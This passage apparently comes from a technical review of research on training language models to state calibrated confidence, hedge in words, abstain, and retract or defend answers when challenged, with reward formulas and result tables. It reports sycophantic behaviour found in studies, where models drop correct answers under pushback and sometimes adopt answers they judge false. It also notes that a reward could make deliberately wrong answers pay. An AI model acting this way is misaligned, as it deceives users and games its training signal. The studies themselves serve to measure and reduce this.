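Damani and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), uses the Brier reward, $R = c - (q-c)^2$, where $c$ is correctness (1 or 0) and $q$ is stated confidence. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which supplies paragraphs of evidence with each question. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. The last three columns of the table show averages over six other question sets.

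| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

An ECE of 0.37 at 63% accuracy implies that the correctness-only model's stated confidence was about 100% on nearly every answer. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and halved it elsewhere, with little or no loss of accuracy. The results were similar for training on mathematics, where RLCR had 72.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.10, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for correctness-only training.

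RLCR also has the model analyse its own uncertainty before giving a number, but most of the improvement did not come from this extra thinking. Asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR without the analysis still reached 0.09.

The RLCR model always answers. It got 37.9% of the HotpotQA questions wrong, compared with 37.0% for the model rewarded only for correctness, so its fabrication rate was no lower. But a developer can turn its confidence scores into abstentions by withholding every answer whose confidence is below a chosen cutoff.

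Wu and colleagues adopted this approach after their stated thresholds failed. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with three sources of confidence. In the first, the model states a probability and receives $2qc - q^2$, which is the RLCR reward in another form. The second replaces the Brier loss with a logarithmic score and keeps $q$ between a small number $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$:

$$R = \frac{1}{\ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}}\left[c\,\ln\frac{q}{\epsilon} + (1-c)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-\epsilon}\right]$$

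An unlimited logarithmic penalty can make a deliberately wrong answer worthwhile. This version avoids this because a deliberately wrong answer at the lowest confidence earns 0, and any answer with a better chance of being correct earns more than 0 on average if its confidence is reported honestly. The third source is the critic, a second network that the algorithm already trains to predict the reward.

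The table gives accuracy, smoothed ECE, and AUROC, first on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and then on SimpleQA's factual questions.

| Confidence from | BeyondAIME | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 29% / 0.63 / 0.72 | 6.2% / 0.82 / 0.56 |
| Correctness-only training | 36% / 0.56 / 0.79 | |
| Brier reward | 40% / 0.18 / 0.90 | 5.8% / 0.46 / 0.70 |
| Logarithmic reward | 36% / 0.17 / 0.85 | |
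| Critic | 39% / 0.06 / 0.88 | 3.1% / 0.67 / 0.73 |

On mathematics, this small model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than GPT-5's did (AUROC 0.90 against 0.71), though GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems. Wu and colleagues conclude from SimpleQA that calibration is a skill independent of factual knowledge. The skill transferred to some extent, as AUROC rose there from 0.56 to 0.70 with no gain in accuracy. But the model's calibration error was 0.46 and its accuracy 5.8%, which implies that its stated confidence averaged about 50%. If answers with less than 50% confidence had been withheld, users would still have seen a wrong answer to more than 40% of the questions.

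Wu and colleagues also trained the model to rate its confidence in each step of a solution, using only the final answer to check the ratings. Multiplying the ratings let the model stay overconfident about each step, since ten steps at 80% multiply to 11%. Using the lowest rating instead pushed the model to identify the weakest step. This raised AUROC for individual steps from 0.62 in the starting model to 0.79, compared with 0.74 when the ratings were multiplied.

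### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that rewarding accuracy and calibration together makes the two objectives conflict. They first trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with correctness-only GRPO. The model's average confidence on the 2024 AIME rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Expected calibration error (ECE) can fall just because accuracy rises, so they also measured positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Positive calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

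Those two figures match the paper's averages for token probabilities, so they describe internal confidence. The same measure fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. Correctness-only training therefore made this model more overconfident internally but less overconfident in its stated confidence.

The paper offers a proof that a right-or-wrong reward leads a model to put all its probability on a single correct solution. This maximises the reward, but so does spreading the probability over several correct solutions. The paper also offers a proof that if right answers tend to carry more confidence than wrong ones, making right answers more likely raises average confidence. In an overconfident model, improving accuracy then conflicts with improving calibration, which requires lower average confidence.

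This conflict arises during training, so it doesn't contradict the theorem behind RLCR, which says that the best accuracy and the best calibration are compatible at the optimum. It is also less general than it sounds, because the derivation treats accuracy as a fixed target for confidence. In practice, getting more answers right also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy.

To separate the two goals, Ma and colleagues have the model write its solution first, then a marker, then its confidence. The reward for a right answer changes only the probabilities of the tokens in the solution. The confidence tokens have their own reward:

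$$R_{\mathrm{conf}} = -\bigl|\,q - \bigl(w\,\bar{c} + (1-w)\,c\bigr)\bigr|$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the share of the group's answers that were right and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The group's share measures difficulty more reliably than a single success or failure, while $c$ gives the model a reason to distinguish its right attempts from its wrong ones. The paper's guarantee of calibration assumes a scoring rule that rewards honest reports, but the absolute difference used here does not always reward them. Suppose $w = 0.5$ and the group gets 60% right. A model that can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones would receive an average penalty of 0.24 for stating 60% confidence, but 0.20 for stating 80%.

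The results were good all the same. The table averages five sets of mathematics problems and uses stated confidence throughout.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Separate rewards | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| Without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

Ma and colleagues say that earlier calibration methods sacrifice accuracy, and RLCR did score lower than correctness-only training on the 2024 AIME, by 32.8% to 40.0%, or about two problems out of 30. On one set of programming tasks, RLCR solved 26.7%, compared with 32.0% for correctness-only training and 31.4% with separate rewards. Averaged over the five mathematics sets, though, RLCR scores only 0.9 points lower than correctness-only training if both models must state their confidence. The gap is 3.9 points if the correctness-only model doesn't have to,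 because that model then scores 60.4%.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, later trained the same starting model with each method and found that rewarding calibration did not reduce accuracy. Over eight mathematics sets, accuracy was 64.2% when only correctness was rewarded, 65.3% with RLCR and 64.7% with separate rewards. ECE was 0.145 for RLCR and 0.122 for separate rewards, though RLCR was marginally better on eight sets from other subjects. So calibration can improve without a loss of accuracy, apparently even when the rewards are not separated.

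### Confidence levels a model never tries

The reason that Granite never learned to decline mathematics problems also limits training on stated confidence. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B and found that fewer than 5% came with a confidence below 50%, even though many were wrong. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that a model states confidence level $i$, $u_i$ the average reward for doing so, and $J$ the average reward over all levels. The training signal on the score $\eta_i$ behind that level is

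$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

A confidence level that the model rarely states therefore gets almost no signal, however good it would be. If the model says "95%" in 99 answers out of 100, the signals on all levels add up to at most 0.02. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B was 39.1% less accurate on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

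Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 answers to each question and sets each answer's target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's score (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model solves a question 60% of the time, a right answer gets a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%. Averaged over all the answers, the targets come to 60%. The training data contain equal numbers of examples at every target level. The model learns to give its wrong answers low confidence without learning to imitate the reasoning behind them.

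All five reinforcement learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried had better ECE and AUROC when training started from CalibSFT. For RLCR, ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects, and accuracy rose by nearly two points on both. CalibSFT alone was less reliable. On other subjects, it made the model less overconfident and improved calibration, but AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612, so the model's confidence distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones less well.

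### Knowing more, guessing less or labelling guesses

With web pages, TruthRL's right answers rose by 7.8 points, which accounts for about a third of the 24-point fall in wrong ones. Correctness-only training raised right answers by 11.5 points on the same questions, so TruthRL's gain probably came from practice in using the pages rather than from rewarding honesty. Without web pages, right answers fell slightly, and abstention accounts for the whole drop in fabrication. Granite's mathematics results are the clearest case of improved ability, because wrong answers fell from 54% to 34% and the model never abstained.

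Models fabricated less mostly because they guessed less, and they were fairly selective about which questions they declined. Random abstention would have left the accuracy of attempted answers unchanged, but TruthRL without web pages raised it from 47% to 70%, and a penalty of 10 raised it from 88.6% to 95.8% on MATH. RLCR only trained models to label their guesses with confidence levels, which helps users who act on the labels.

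If most of the benefit comes from choosing which answers to show, a developer may not need to retrain the answering model. Terven and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-14B on trivia questions. They used reinforcement learning to teach the model when to abstain, in four variants with three runs each. For comparison, they left the original model unchanged and trained a separate selector on 8,000 of the original model's answers to predict which were right. The system showed an answer only if the selector's calibrated estimate exceeded the required threshold. As a baseline, they applied the same rule to the original model's estimate that its answer was true.

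The reinforcement learning variants showed no consistent gains. The selector did not change the underlying model's knowledge, but it raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Right answers rose from roughly 16% to 26% of all questions, while wrong answers stayed at about 4.5%.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to reinforcement learning, since each run used only 504 questions and the selector had 2,000. The selector also didn't generalize well. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, it beat the baseline filter but scored lower than a system that declined every question.

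## Training models to put uncertainty into words

Reinforcement learning with a Brier reward can teach a model to state accurate percentages, but it also trains the answers, so they can change too. Some researchers have tried to change only the wording. If a model names a particular film director before training, it should name the same one afterwards and add "possibly" when it is unsure. This training tests fairly directly whether expressed confidence can change without a change in fabrication.

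### Confidence in arithmetic

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. They collected GPT-3's answers before the fine-tuning, so that the training wouldn't change them. Each training example showed GPT-3 a question with its own answer and taught it to add a confidence level. The target level was GPT-3's accuracy on questions of the same type. This target is crude, because an easy multiplication question gets the same low confidence as the hard ones of its type.

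GPT-3 was trained to state its confidence as a percentage on addition and subtraction questions, where its median accuracy across question types was 21%. The skill carried over to only one of two new test sets. On questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 100, median accuracy was 65%. The stated percentages had a Brier score of 0.22 on this set, better than stating the same percentage every time (0.34) or using token probabilities (0.37), though the model was still underconfident. On multiplication and division, the stated percentages scored 0.155, about the same as a constant percentage (0.153) and worse than token probabilities (0.104).

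Lin and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-3 to express its confidence with five verbal labels. Labels ranging from "lowest" to "highest" worked very slightly less well than the arbitrary names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom". GPT-3 had evidently learned to match each label to a range of accuracy, and the ordinary meanings of the words didn't help. Readers, however, would have to be told what each name stood for.

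### Scoring a text by its reader's forecasts

A long text makes many claims, so a single confidence level can't cover them all. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) judged a text by how well its readers could use it to forecast the answers to related questions. A reader sees a paragraph and then a question, and assigns probabilities to the possible answers while ignoring background knowledge. The text is calibrated if those probabilities match how often the answers turn out to be correct.

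They trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. First, the model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and a larger model merged them into one, turning the frequency of each claim into a statement of confidence. Llama learned to write the merged version directly. The second stage was reinforcement learning with a model standing in for the reader. If the reader gives the true answer $y$ a probability of $f_y$, the reward is $\ln f_y$. Suppose that, given what the model knows, each possible answer has probability $p_y$. The average reward is then

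$$\sum_y p_y \ln f_y = -H(p) - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,f)$$

where $H(p)$ is the uncertainty that the model's knowledge leaves open, and the second term is the gap between the reader's forecast and $p$, which is zero when they match. Unlike a logarithmic reward for confidence in the model's own answer, this one gives no reason to be deliberately wrong, because a misleading paragraph would lower the probability of the true answer.

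The trained model gave both human and simulated readers better-calibrated forecasts than a version trained only for factual accuracy, with equal or better accuracy. The improvement also carried over to biographies, which were not part of the training.

However, this method also changes what the models claim. Band and colleagues attribute a surprising gain in accuracy on the biographies to less precise claims. Hedging also did not prevent fabrication. In one example about Rory Byrne, a South African racing car designer, the model trained for accuracy called him British. The hedging model wrote that it "believed" he was British and was uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland.

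### From agreement to a hedge

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) introduced Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT) in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. FUT is designed to keep the model's answers the same, and it needs questions but no correct answers. They applied it to three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using 5,654 questions from PopQA, mostly about who directed or wrote a work.

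The model answers each question ten times. For each answer, a program checks how many of the other nine contradict it, and the share that don't contradict it is used as the model's confidence in that answer. A table based on studies of how people understand hedging words converts this share into a hedge. Another language model rewrites the answer to include the hedge, or a template adds it at the end. The original model can then be fine-tuned on the hedged versions of its own answers.

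Suppose the question is who directed a certain film, and the model names Anna Marsh seven times, Paul Reed twice and Louise Grant once.

| Name | Times given | Agreement among the other nine | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh | 7 | 6 of 9 (67%) | "likely" |
| Reed | 2 | 1 of 9 (11%) | "almost impossible" |
| Grant | 1 | 0 of 9 (0%) | "impossible" |

All ten answers can go into the training data, so the model should still name Marsh about 70% of the time, now adding "It is likely that". If Reed directed the film, those answers are still wrong, but "likely" means a probability of 55% to 70%, so readers can tell that the name could well be wrong and is worth checking. In that case, the model will also call the right answer almost impossible when it names Reed.

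The hedge reflects only how consistently the model answers. If all ten answers had named Marsh, the hedge would have been "certain" even though Marsh was wrong. Eikema and colleagues' method aims to make expressed confidence match internal confidence, which is closer to honesty than to calibration. They acknowledge that it does not stop a model from being confidently wrong.

### How far the answers stayed the same

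Eikema and colleagues measured this match with a score on which 1 means that the hedges fit the model's internal confidence perfectly and 0.5 means that they are unrelated to it. Before training, OLMo 2 13B scored 0.52 on PopQA, and 0.58 when the prompt asked it to hedge. After training with hedges placed within the answers, it scored 0.78. It also scored 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA, which were not in the training data but, like PopQA, consist of short factual questions.

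Accuracy fell a little on all three sets.

| OLMo 2 13B | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 44.7% | 66.1% |
| Hedges woven in | 21.9% | 41.4% | 65.7% |
| Hedges added at the end | 23.1% | 41.1% | 64.9% |

The largest losses, 3.3 and 3.6 percentage points, were on Natural Questions. On PopQA, the share of questions without a right answer rose from 76.4% to 78.1% with woven hedges. FUT doesn't train models to abstain, so nearly all of these were presumably wrong answers, and the fabrication rate hardly moved. The grading was also generous, since any answer containing the correct name counted as right, even if it described that name as impossible.

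Accuracy can stay the same while a model swaps one wrong answer for another, so Eikema and colleagues also compared the answers themselves. They drew 20 answers to each PopQA question before and after training, grouped them by meaning, and calculated the total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \bigl|P_{\mathrm{before}}(k) - P_{\mathrm{after}}(k)\bigr|$$

where $P(k)$ is the share of answers with meaning $k$. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. The results were close to the distance between two batches from the untrained model. Adding hedges at the end changed the answers less than asking the untrained model to hedge did.

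This is good evidence against a large shift, but a modest one could have gone unnoticed. Two batches of 20 answers differ by chance, especially when a model spreads its guesses over many names. The automatic grouping also agreed only moderately with the researchers' grouping on ten questions (0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers also balanced the training data across confidence levels, which could change the mix of answers to a given question. They did not run this comparison on the other two datasets.

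At the lowest confidence levels, the wording is hard to separate from the answer. After training with woven hedges, OLMo 2 13B called 34% of its PopQA answers "impossible" and another 20% "almost impossible". "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us" is a denial, and "I don't know" would usually be more useful. "Impossible" is also too strong for a confidence of up to 10%.

### Correcting confidence with a few known answers

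Agreement among a model's sampled answers can be measured without knowing the right answer, but it often overstates accuracy. EliCal (Elicitation-Then-Calibration) adds a second training stage to correct for this. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) attached a small trainable module to a frozen model and trained the module to give a confidence score before the model answers. It first learned from about 560,000 questions to predict how well 20 sampled answers would agree with the model's main answer. It then learned from 1,000 questions with known answers to predict what share of the samples would be right.

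The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over test questions from the five datasets used in training and then over five other datasets.

| Training | AUROC | ECE | AUROC elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 known answers only | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| EliCal with 1,000 known answers | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
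| 560,000 known answers only | 0.86 | | 0.86 | |

EliCal reached about 98% of the AUROC from full supervision with 0.18% of the labels. That figure slightly overstates the result because random guessing already scores 0.5. EliCal achieved about 95% of full supervision's gain over chance, and about 89% with Llama3-8B. Ni and colleagues also used the test questions from the training datasets to choose which saved version of each model to keep, so the results on the other five datasets are probably a fairer guide.

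The correction mattered most where agreement among the samples poorly predicted whether an answer was correct. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts, agreement had an AUROC of only 0.55, compared with 0.82 for EliCal. Hedges based on agreement alone would have been little help to readers in deciding which of those answers to trust.

Since the original model is frozen, a developer can generate answers without the addition and keep them unchanged. But EliCal produces only a number. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts confidence into words without retraining the model. The system estimates the confidence that a finished answer conveys and corrects that estimate using questions with known answers. It then finds hedges of about the right strength and has another language model rewrite the answer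 with them. In the best case, this reduced calibration error by 58% on the kind of questions used for the correction. Because the hedges are added after the answer is written, only an error in the rewriting could change the answer itself.

### Hedges compared with percentages

A model might convey less information when it says "probably" instead of "70%". Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* They collected human ratings of hedged sentences, trained a small model to convert hedges into numbers, and then compared hedges with stated percentages. The table shows ECE and AUROC for four of the ten models they tested on SimpleQA.

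| Model | Hedges, no instruction | Hedges on request | Percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 / 0.62 | 0.20 / 0.82 | 0.49 / 0.49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.30 / 0.51 | 0.19 / 0.70 | 0.46 / 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 / 0.76 | 0.34 / 0.81 | 0.29 / 0.81 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 / 0.50 | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.72 |

Seven of the ten models were better calibrated when they hedged in words than when they gave percentages. On discrimination, measured by AUROC, the models split evenly between the two formats. The AUROC scores also reflect abstention, which counted as zero confidence, so a model could raise its score by declining questions it would have got wrong.

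Tao and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to hedge without being asked. They based the strength of each hedge on the variation among the model's own answers, but other models wrote the training sentences, using the correct answers. AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on Natural Questions and from 0.48 to 0.58 on SimpleQA. They didn't report accuracy before and after training, so it's unclear how much the answers changed. Gekhman and colleagues found that training a model to state facts it doesn't know can increase fabrication. Hedging those facts may not prevent this.

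In a larger comparison, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) also found that confidence was better calibrated when stated in words than in percentages. The study covered 23 versions of open models in seven languages, and stated percentages were the worst-calibrated measure. Models tuned to follow instructions generally had better-calibrated stated confidence than their base versions, in both words and percentages, but worse-calibrated internal confidence. The difference in stated confidence may be partly because base models are bad at following a request to state their confidence.

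### What readers understand by a hedge

This training might teach a model only a cautious style, which seems to be what happens when models are simply told to hedge. The three models Eikema and colleagues tested scored only 0.55 to 0.59 on PopQA under that instruction. After FUT with woven hedges, they scored 0.71 to 0.79, so the hedges had come to depend on how consistent the answers were. Replacing the whole vocabulary with phrases such as "good chance" and "highly improbable" worked just as well (0.80). However, GPT-5 judged the strength of the hedges using examples from the same vocabulary as the training. A high score therefore shows that a model uses its vocabulary consistently, but is weaker evidence that an ordinary reader would understand it.

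People read hedges differently. Tao and colleagues note that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70% confidence. Their dataset probably understates this disagreement, because they discarded ratings more than one standard deviation from the average and kept only about a quarter of the 50,000 they collected.

Terranova and colleagues instead asked native speakers for the lowest and highest confidence that each sentence might convey. The average range was 23 percentage points wide in English and 29 in Hindi, and some people's ranges for the same sentence did not overlap. Italian and Hindi speakers rated the least certain sentences higher than speakers of most other languages did, while Japanese speakers rated the most certain ones lower. Each language had at most ten readers and its own set of sentences, written by a language model, so these differences may not all come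 from the languages themselves.

A model's hedges can therefore match its confidence and still mislead some readers. Percentages would remove much of the ambiguity. Band and colleagues showed that people could make calibrated forecasts from their model's texts, but they note that many of the model's confidence statements were percentages or similarly clear.

### Changing the wording without reducing fabrication

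FUT comes close to separating expressed confidence from fabrication. It changed the model's hedges a great deal but its answers little, probably because the model trained on its own answers and was not rewarded for finding better ones. The separation is less clear in Band and colleagues' work, where the reward also affected the content, and in Tao and colleagues' fine-tuning, which supplied the correct answers. None of these studies tested whether a model that hedges well is also quicker to admit an error.

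Whether "It is likely that Anna Marsh directed the film" is a fabrication depends on the definition. It does not quite present a false answer as fact, but the fabrication rate still counts it. A developer could lower that rate by withholding every PopQA answer that OLMo 2 13B hedged with a phrase weaker than "possible". The system would then answer only about 27% of the questions, so its fabrication rate could be no higher than that, compared with about 78% when it answers everything. It would also lose any correct answers it withheld.

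## Retracting or defending a wrong answer when challenged

A model can hedge to warn users that an answer may be wrong before anyone questions it. It can admit an error later, when it must either defend the answer or retract it. Since the answer may be right or wrong, there are four possible outcomes.

Many experiments report only how often answers change. Suppose three models each start with 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and a user objects to all 100.

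| Model | Wrong, retracted | Wrong, defended | Right, defended | Right, given up | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 40 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| E | 16 | 24 | 36 | 24 | 40 |
| F | 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40 |

All three models change 40 answers. But D retracts only its errors, E backs down at random, and F gives up only right answers.

Even the four separate counts don't measure honesty in the narrow sense, because they depend on whether the model's answers are correct, not on whether the model believes them. A model that drops a right answer it still believes, just because the user objected, is less honest than one that defends an error it believes. Some replies are also hard to classify. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested responses to users' own false claims, and 29% of the replies to requests for information mixed disagreement with affirmation.

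### Models seldom retract unprompted

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied whether models retract wrong answers when nobody challenges them. They counted any immediate acknowledgment that the answer was wrong as a retraction, whether or not a better answer followed.

Yang and Jia began with questions that often lead to fabrication. Some asked for a person with a given profession and birthplace, such as a politician born in New York City. Others named a celebrity's little-known parent and asked for that person's child. They sampled a model's answers and checked them with separate questions. If the model had named Hillary Clinton, for example, they asked it where she was born. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's own replies contradicted it, so the model had the knowledge to catch the mistake. They also kept right answers that the model could verify.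 They then placed each answer in the model's turn and let the model continue.

| Model | Wrong answers retracted, birthplace questions | Wrong answers retracted, celebrity questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 13.2% | 1.5% |

The larger Llama-3.1-70B retracted 53% of its wrong answers to birthplace questions.

These rates partly reflect the model's tendency to answer briefly. On birthplace questions, Llama-3.1-8B stopped right after the name 74% of the time. When Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the name, so that the model had to continue the sentence, it retracted 57% of its wrong answers. Rewording the question to begin "Can you name" raised the retraction rate to 46%, while ending it with "Just name one" lowered the rate to 6%.

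A model that keeps a wrong answer might represent it as true, or might represent it as false and not say so. To find out which, Yang and Jia trained probes on true and false answers to unrelated trivia and science questions, then applied them to the model's activations just after each answer. The probes predicted retraction much better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The models mostly kept wrong answers that they represented as true at that moment, even though they had the knowledge to reject them. If the probes measure belief, most of these failures to retract were not lies.

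Three measures of uncertainty, based on token probabilities and repeated sampling, predicted retraction barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.505 to 0.533. A model can evidently be unsure of an answer without representing it as false.

### Steering belief and training retraction

To test whether belief causes retraction, Yang and Jia took the average difference in activations between true and false answers to the unrelated questions. They added or subtracted this difference at the last token of the model's answer. They also fine-tuned the model on examples ending in "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer", then steered it the same way.

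The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on birthplace questions. Half of the test answers were right, so the last column can be calculated from the reported precision (the share of retractions that were of wrong answers).

| Version | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 26% | 3% |
| Original, steered towards "false" | 93% | 87% |
| Original, steered towards "true" | 1% | 0% |
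| Fine-tuned | 85% | 24% |
| Fine-tuned, steered towards "false" | 100% | 99% |
| Fine-tuned, steered towards "true" | 28% | 3% |

Steering towards "false" made the model retract nearly everything, but it didn't help the model find its errors. The same method had a smaller effect on mathematics. Among 188 solutions containing a mistake, steering towards "false" at the mistake led to a correct final answer in 38% of cases, compared with 18% for steering towards "true". The change in belief therefore seems to account for only about 20 percentage points.

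Fine-tuning was more selective, although the model also began to retract about a quarter of its right answers to birthplace questions. After fine-tuning, the original steering direction still controlled retraction, and the original probes matched the facts more closely. Yang and Jia conclude that fine-tuning reused the existing link between belief and retraction and made the beliefs more accurate. However, the test questions resembled the training questions. The training also taught the model to give a verdict after every answer, which won't necessarily lead it to volunteer a correction in ordinary conversation or report a failure at the end of a long task.

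*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) also fine-tuned the same Llama model on responses that went off topic, acknowledged the error and then answered properly. When steering pushed the model off topic, the fine-tuned versions tried to correct themselves more often but were no more successful. They may have learned to acknowledge errors without learning to fix them, or the steering may have disrupted their second attempts because it was still active.

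### Asking "Are you sure?"

In most experiments on error admission, a user challenges the model's answer. In the FlipFlop experiment of 2023, Laban and colleagues asked ten models "Are you sure?" and found that all ten became less accurate. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) report in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that chat models in early studies gave up 10% to 80% of their right answers, depending on the model and the wording.

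More recent studies also show that the wording of the challenge matters. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), "Are you sure?" alone changed between 4% and 11% of answers, while an explicit false claim changed between 15% and 34%. *Certainty robustness* (2026), a benchmark also built on "Are you sure?", distinguishes all four outcomes.

Aamir (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, challenged both the right and wrong answers of two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The models replaced 42% and 43% of their right answers with wrong ones, but corrected only about 13% of their wrong answers. At these rates, challenging every answer would lower accuracy unless fewer than about a quarter of the answers were right at first. Aamir also found that grading by text matching underestimated capitulation by 18 to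 24 percentage points.

Users who object to an answer often suggest another one, and Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the objection from the suggested answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 200 trivia questions, 119 of them correctly. Tran then repeated the conversations, varying the user's second message.

| User's second message | Wrong → right | Still wrong | Still right | Right → wrong |
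|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 81 | 114 | 5 |
| Objects | 12 | 69 | 48 | 71 |
| States the right answer | 57 | 24 | 109 | 10 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 80 | 42 | 77 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 0 | 81 | 89 | 30 |

The model reversed similar numbers of results after a bare objection (83) and after being told the right answer (67), but its accuracy was 30% in the first case and 83% in the second. The objection led it to give up most of its right answers and correct few of its wrong ones.

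Some models were more selective. When the user objected and supplied an answer, Phi-4 accepted 50 right corrections and gave up only 8 right answers for wrong ones. Llama-3-8B accepted 48 right corrections but gave up 56 right answers.

These results are more about correcting errors than admitting them, because a reply counted as "still wrong" can withdraw the answer without finding a better one. Of the 81 answers that stayed wrong when Tran asked again, asking up to the fifth turn corrected two and starting a new chat corrected none. When Tran let the model abstain, it did so on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of those it had answered correctly both times. Stating the right answer corrected 75% to 95% of the wrong answers, depending on the wording.

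### Four measures of confidence under persuasion

Tran also measured the model's confidence in three ways, before and after the user objected and stated a wrong answer. The first was token likelihood, the average probability of the words in the answer. The second was a truth judgement, the probability the model assigns to its current answer being true. The third was a probe trained on first answers to predict whether they were right.

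| Confidence measure | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Token likelihood | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Truth judgement | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Probe | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

Tran argues that the fall in the ECE of stated confidence does not reflect better calibration. Average stated confidence fell from 28% to 10% while accuracy fell from 59% to 44%, so the model was about 30 points underconfident both before and after persuasion. Token likelihood rose slightly even though more of the answers were wrong. A developer who tracked only one of these measures could conclude that persuasion had improved calibration, worsened it or left it unchanged.

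The calibration of the truth judgement hardly changed because the judgement changed along with the answers. When the model swapped a right answer for the user's wrong one, the judgement fell by 0.85 on average, compared with 0.17 when the answer was wrong from the start. So the model seems to have adopted answers that it judged to be false. This is closer to dishonesty than the failures to retract that Yang and Jia studied, where the models mostly represented their wrong answers internally as true. But the finding comes from one small model and one set of questions, and no comparable test shows how common this behaviour is.

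### Overconfidence and over-reaction

Models can seem too reluctant to change an answer in one conversation and too willing in another. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found two biases that could explain this. They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave them advice attributed to a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy. The prompt containing the advice either showed or hid the answering model's first choice. The researchers estimated the answering model's internal confidence from token probabilities.

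Showing Gemma 3 12B its own choice made it more confident and reduced how often it changed its answer, from 32.5% of cases to 13.1%. This fits the earlier finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that models are more confident in an answer placed in their own turn.

Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

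$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 0.63$$

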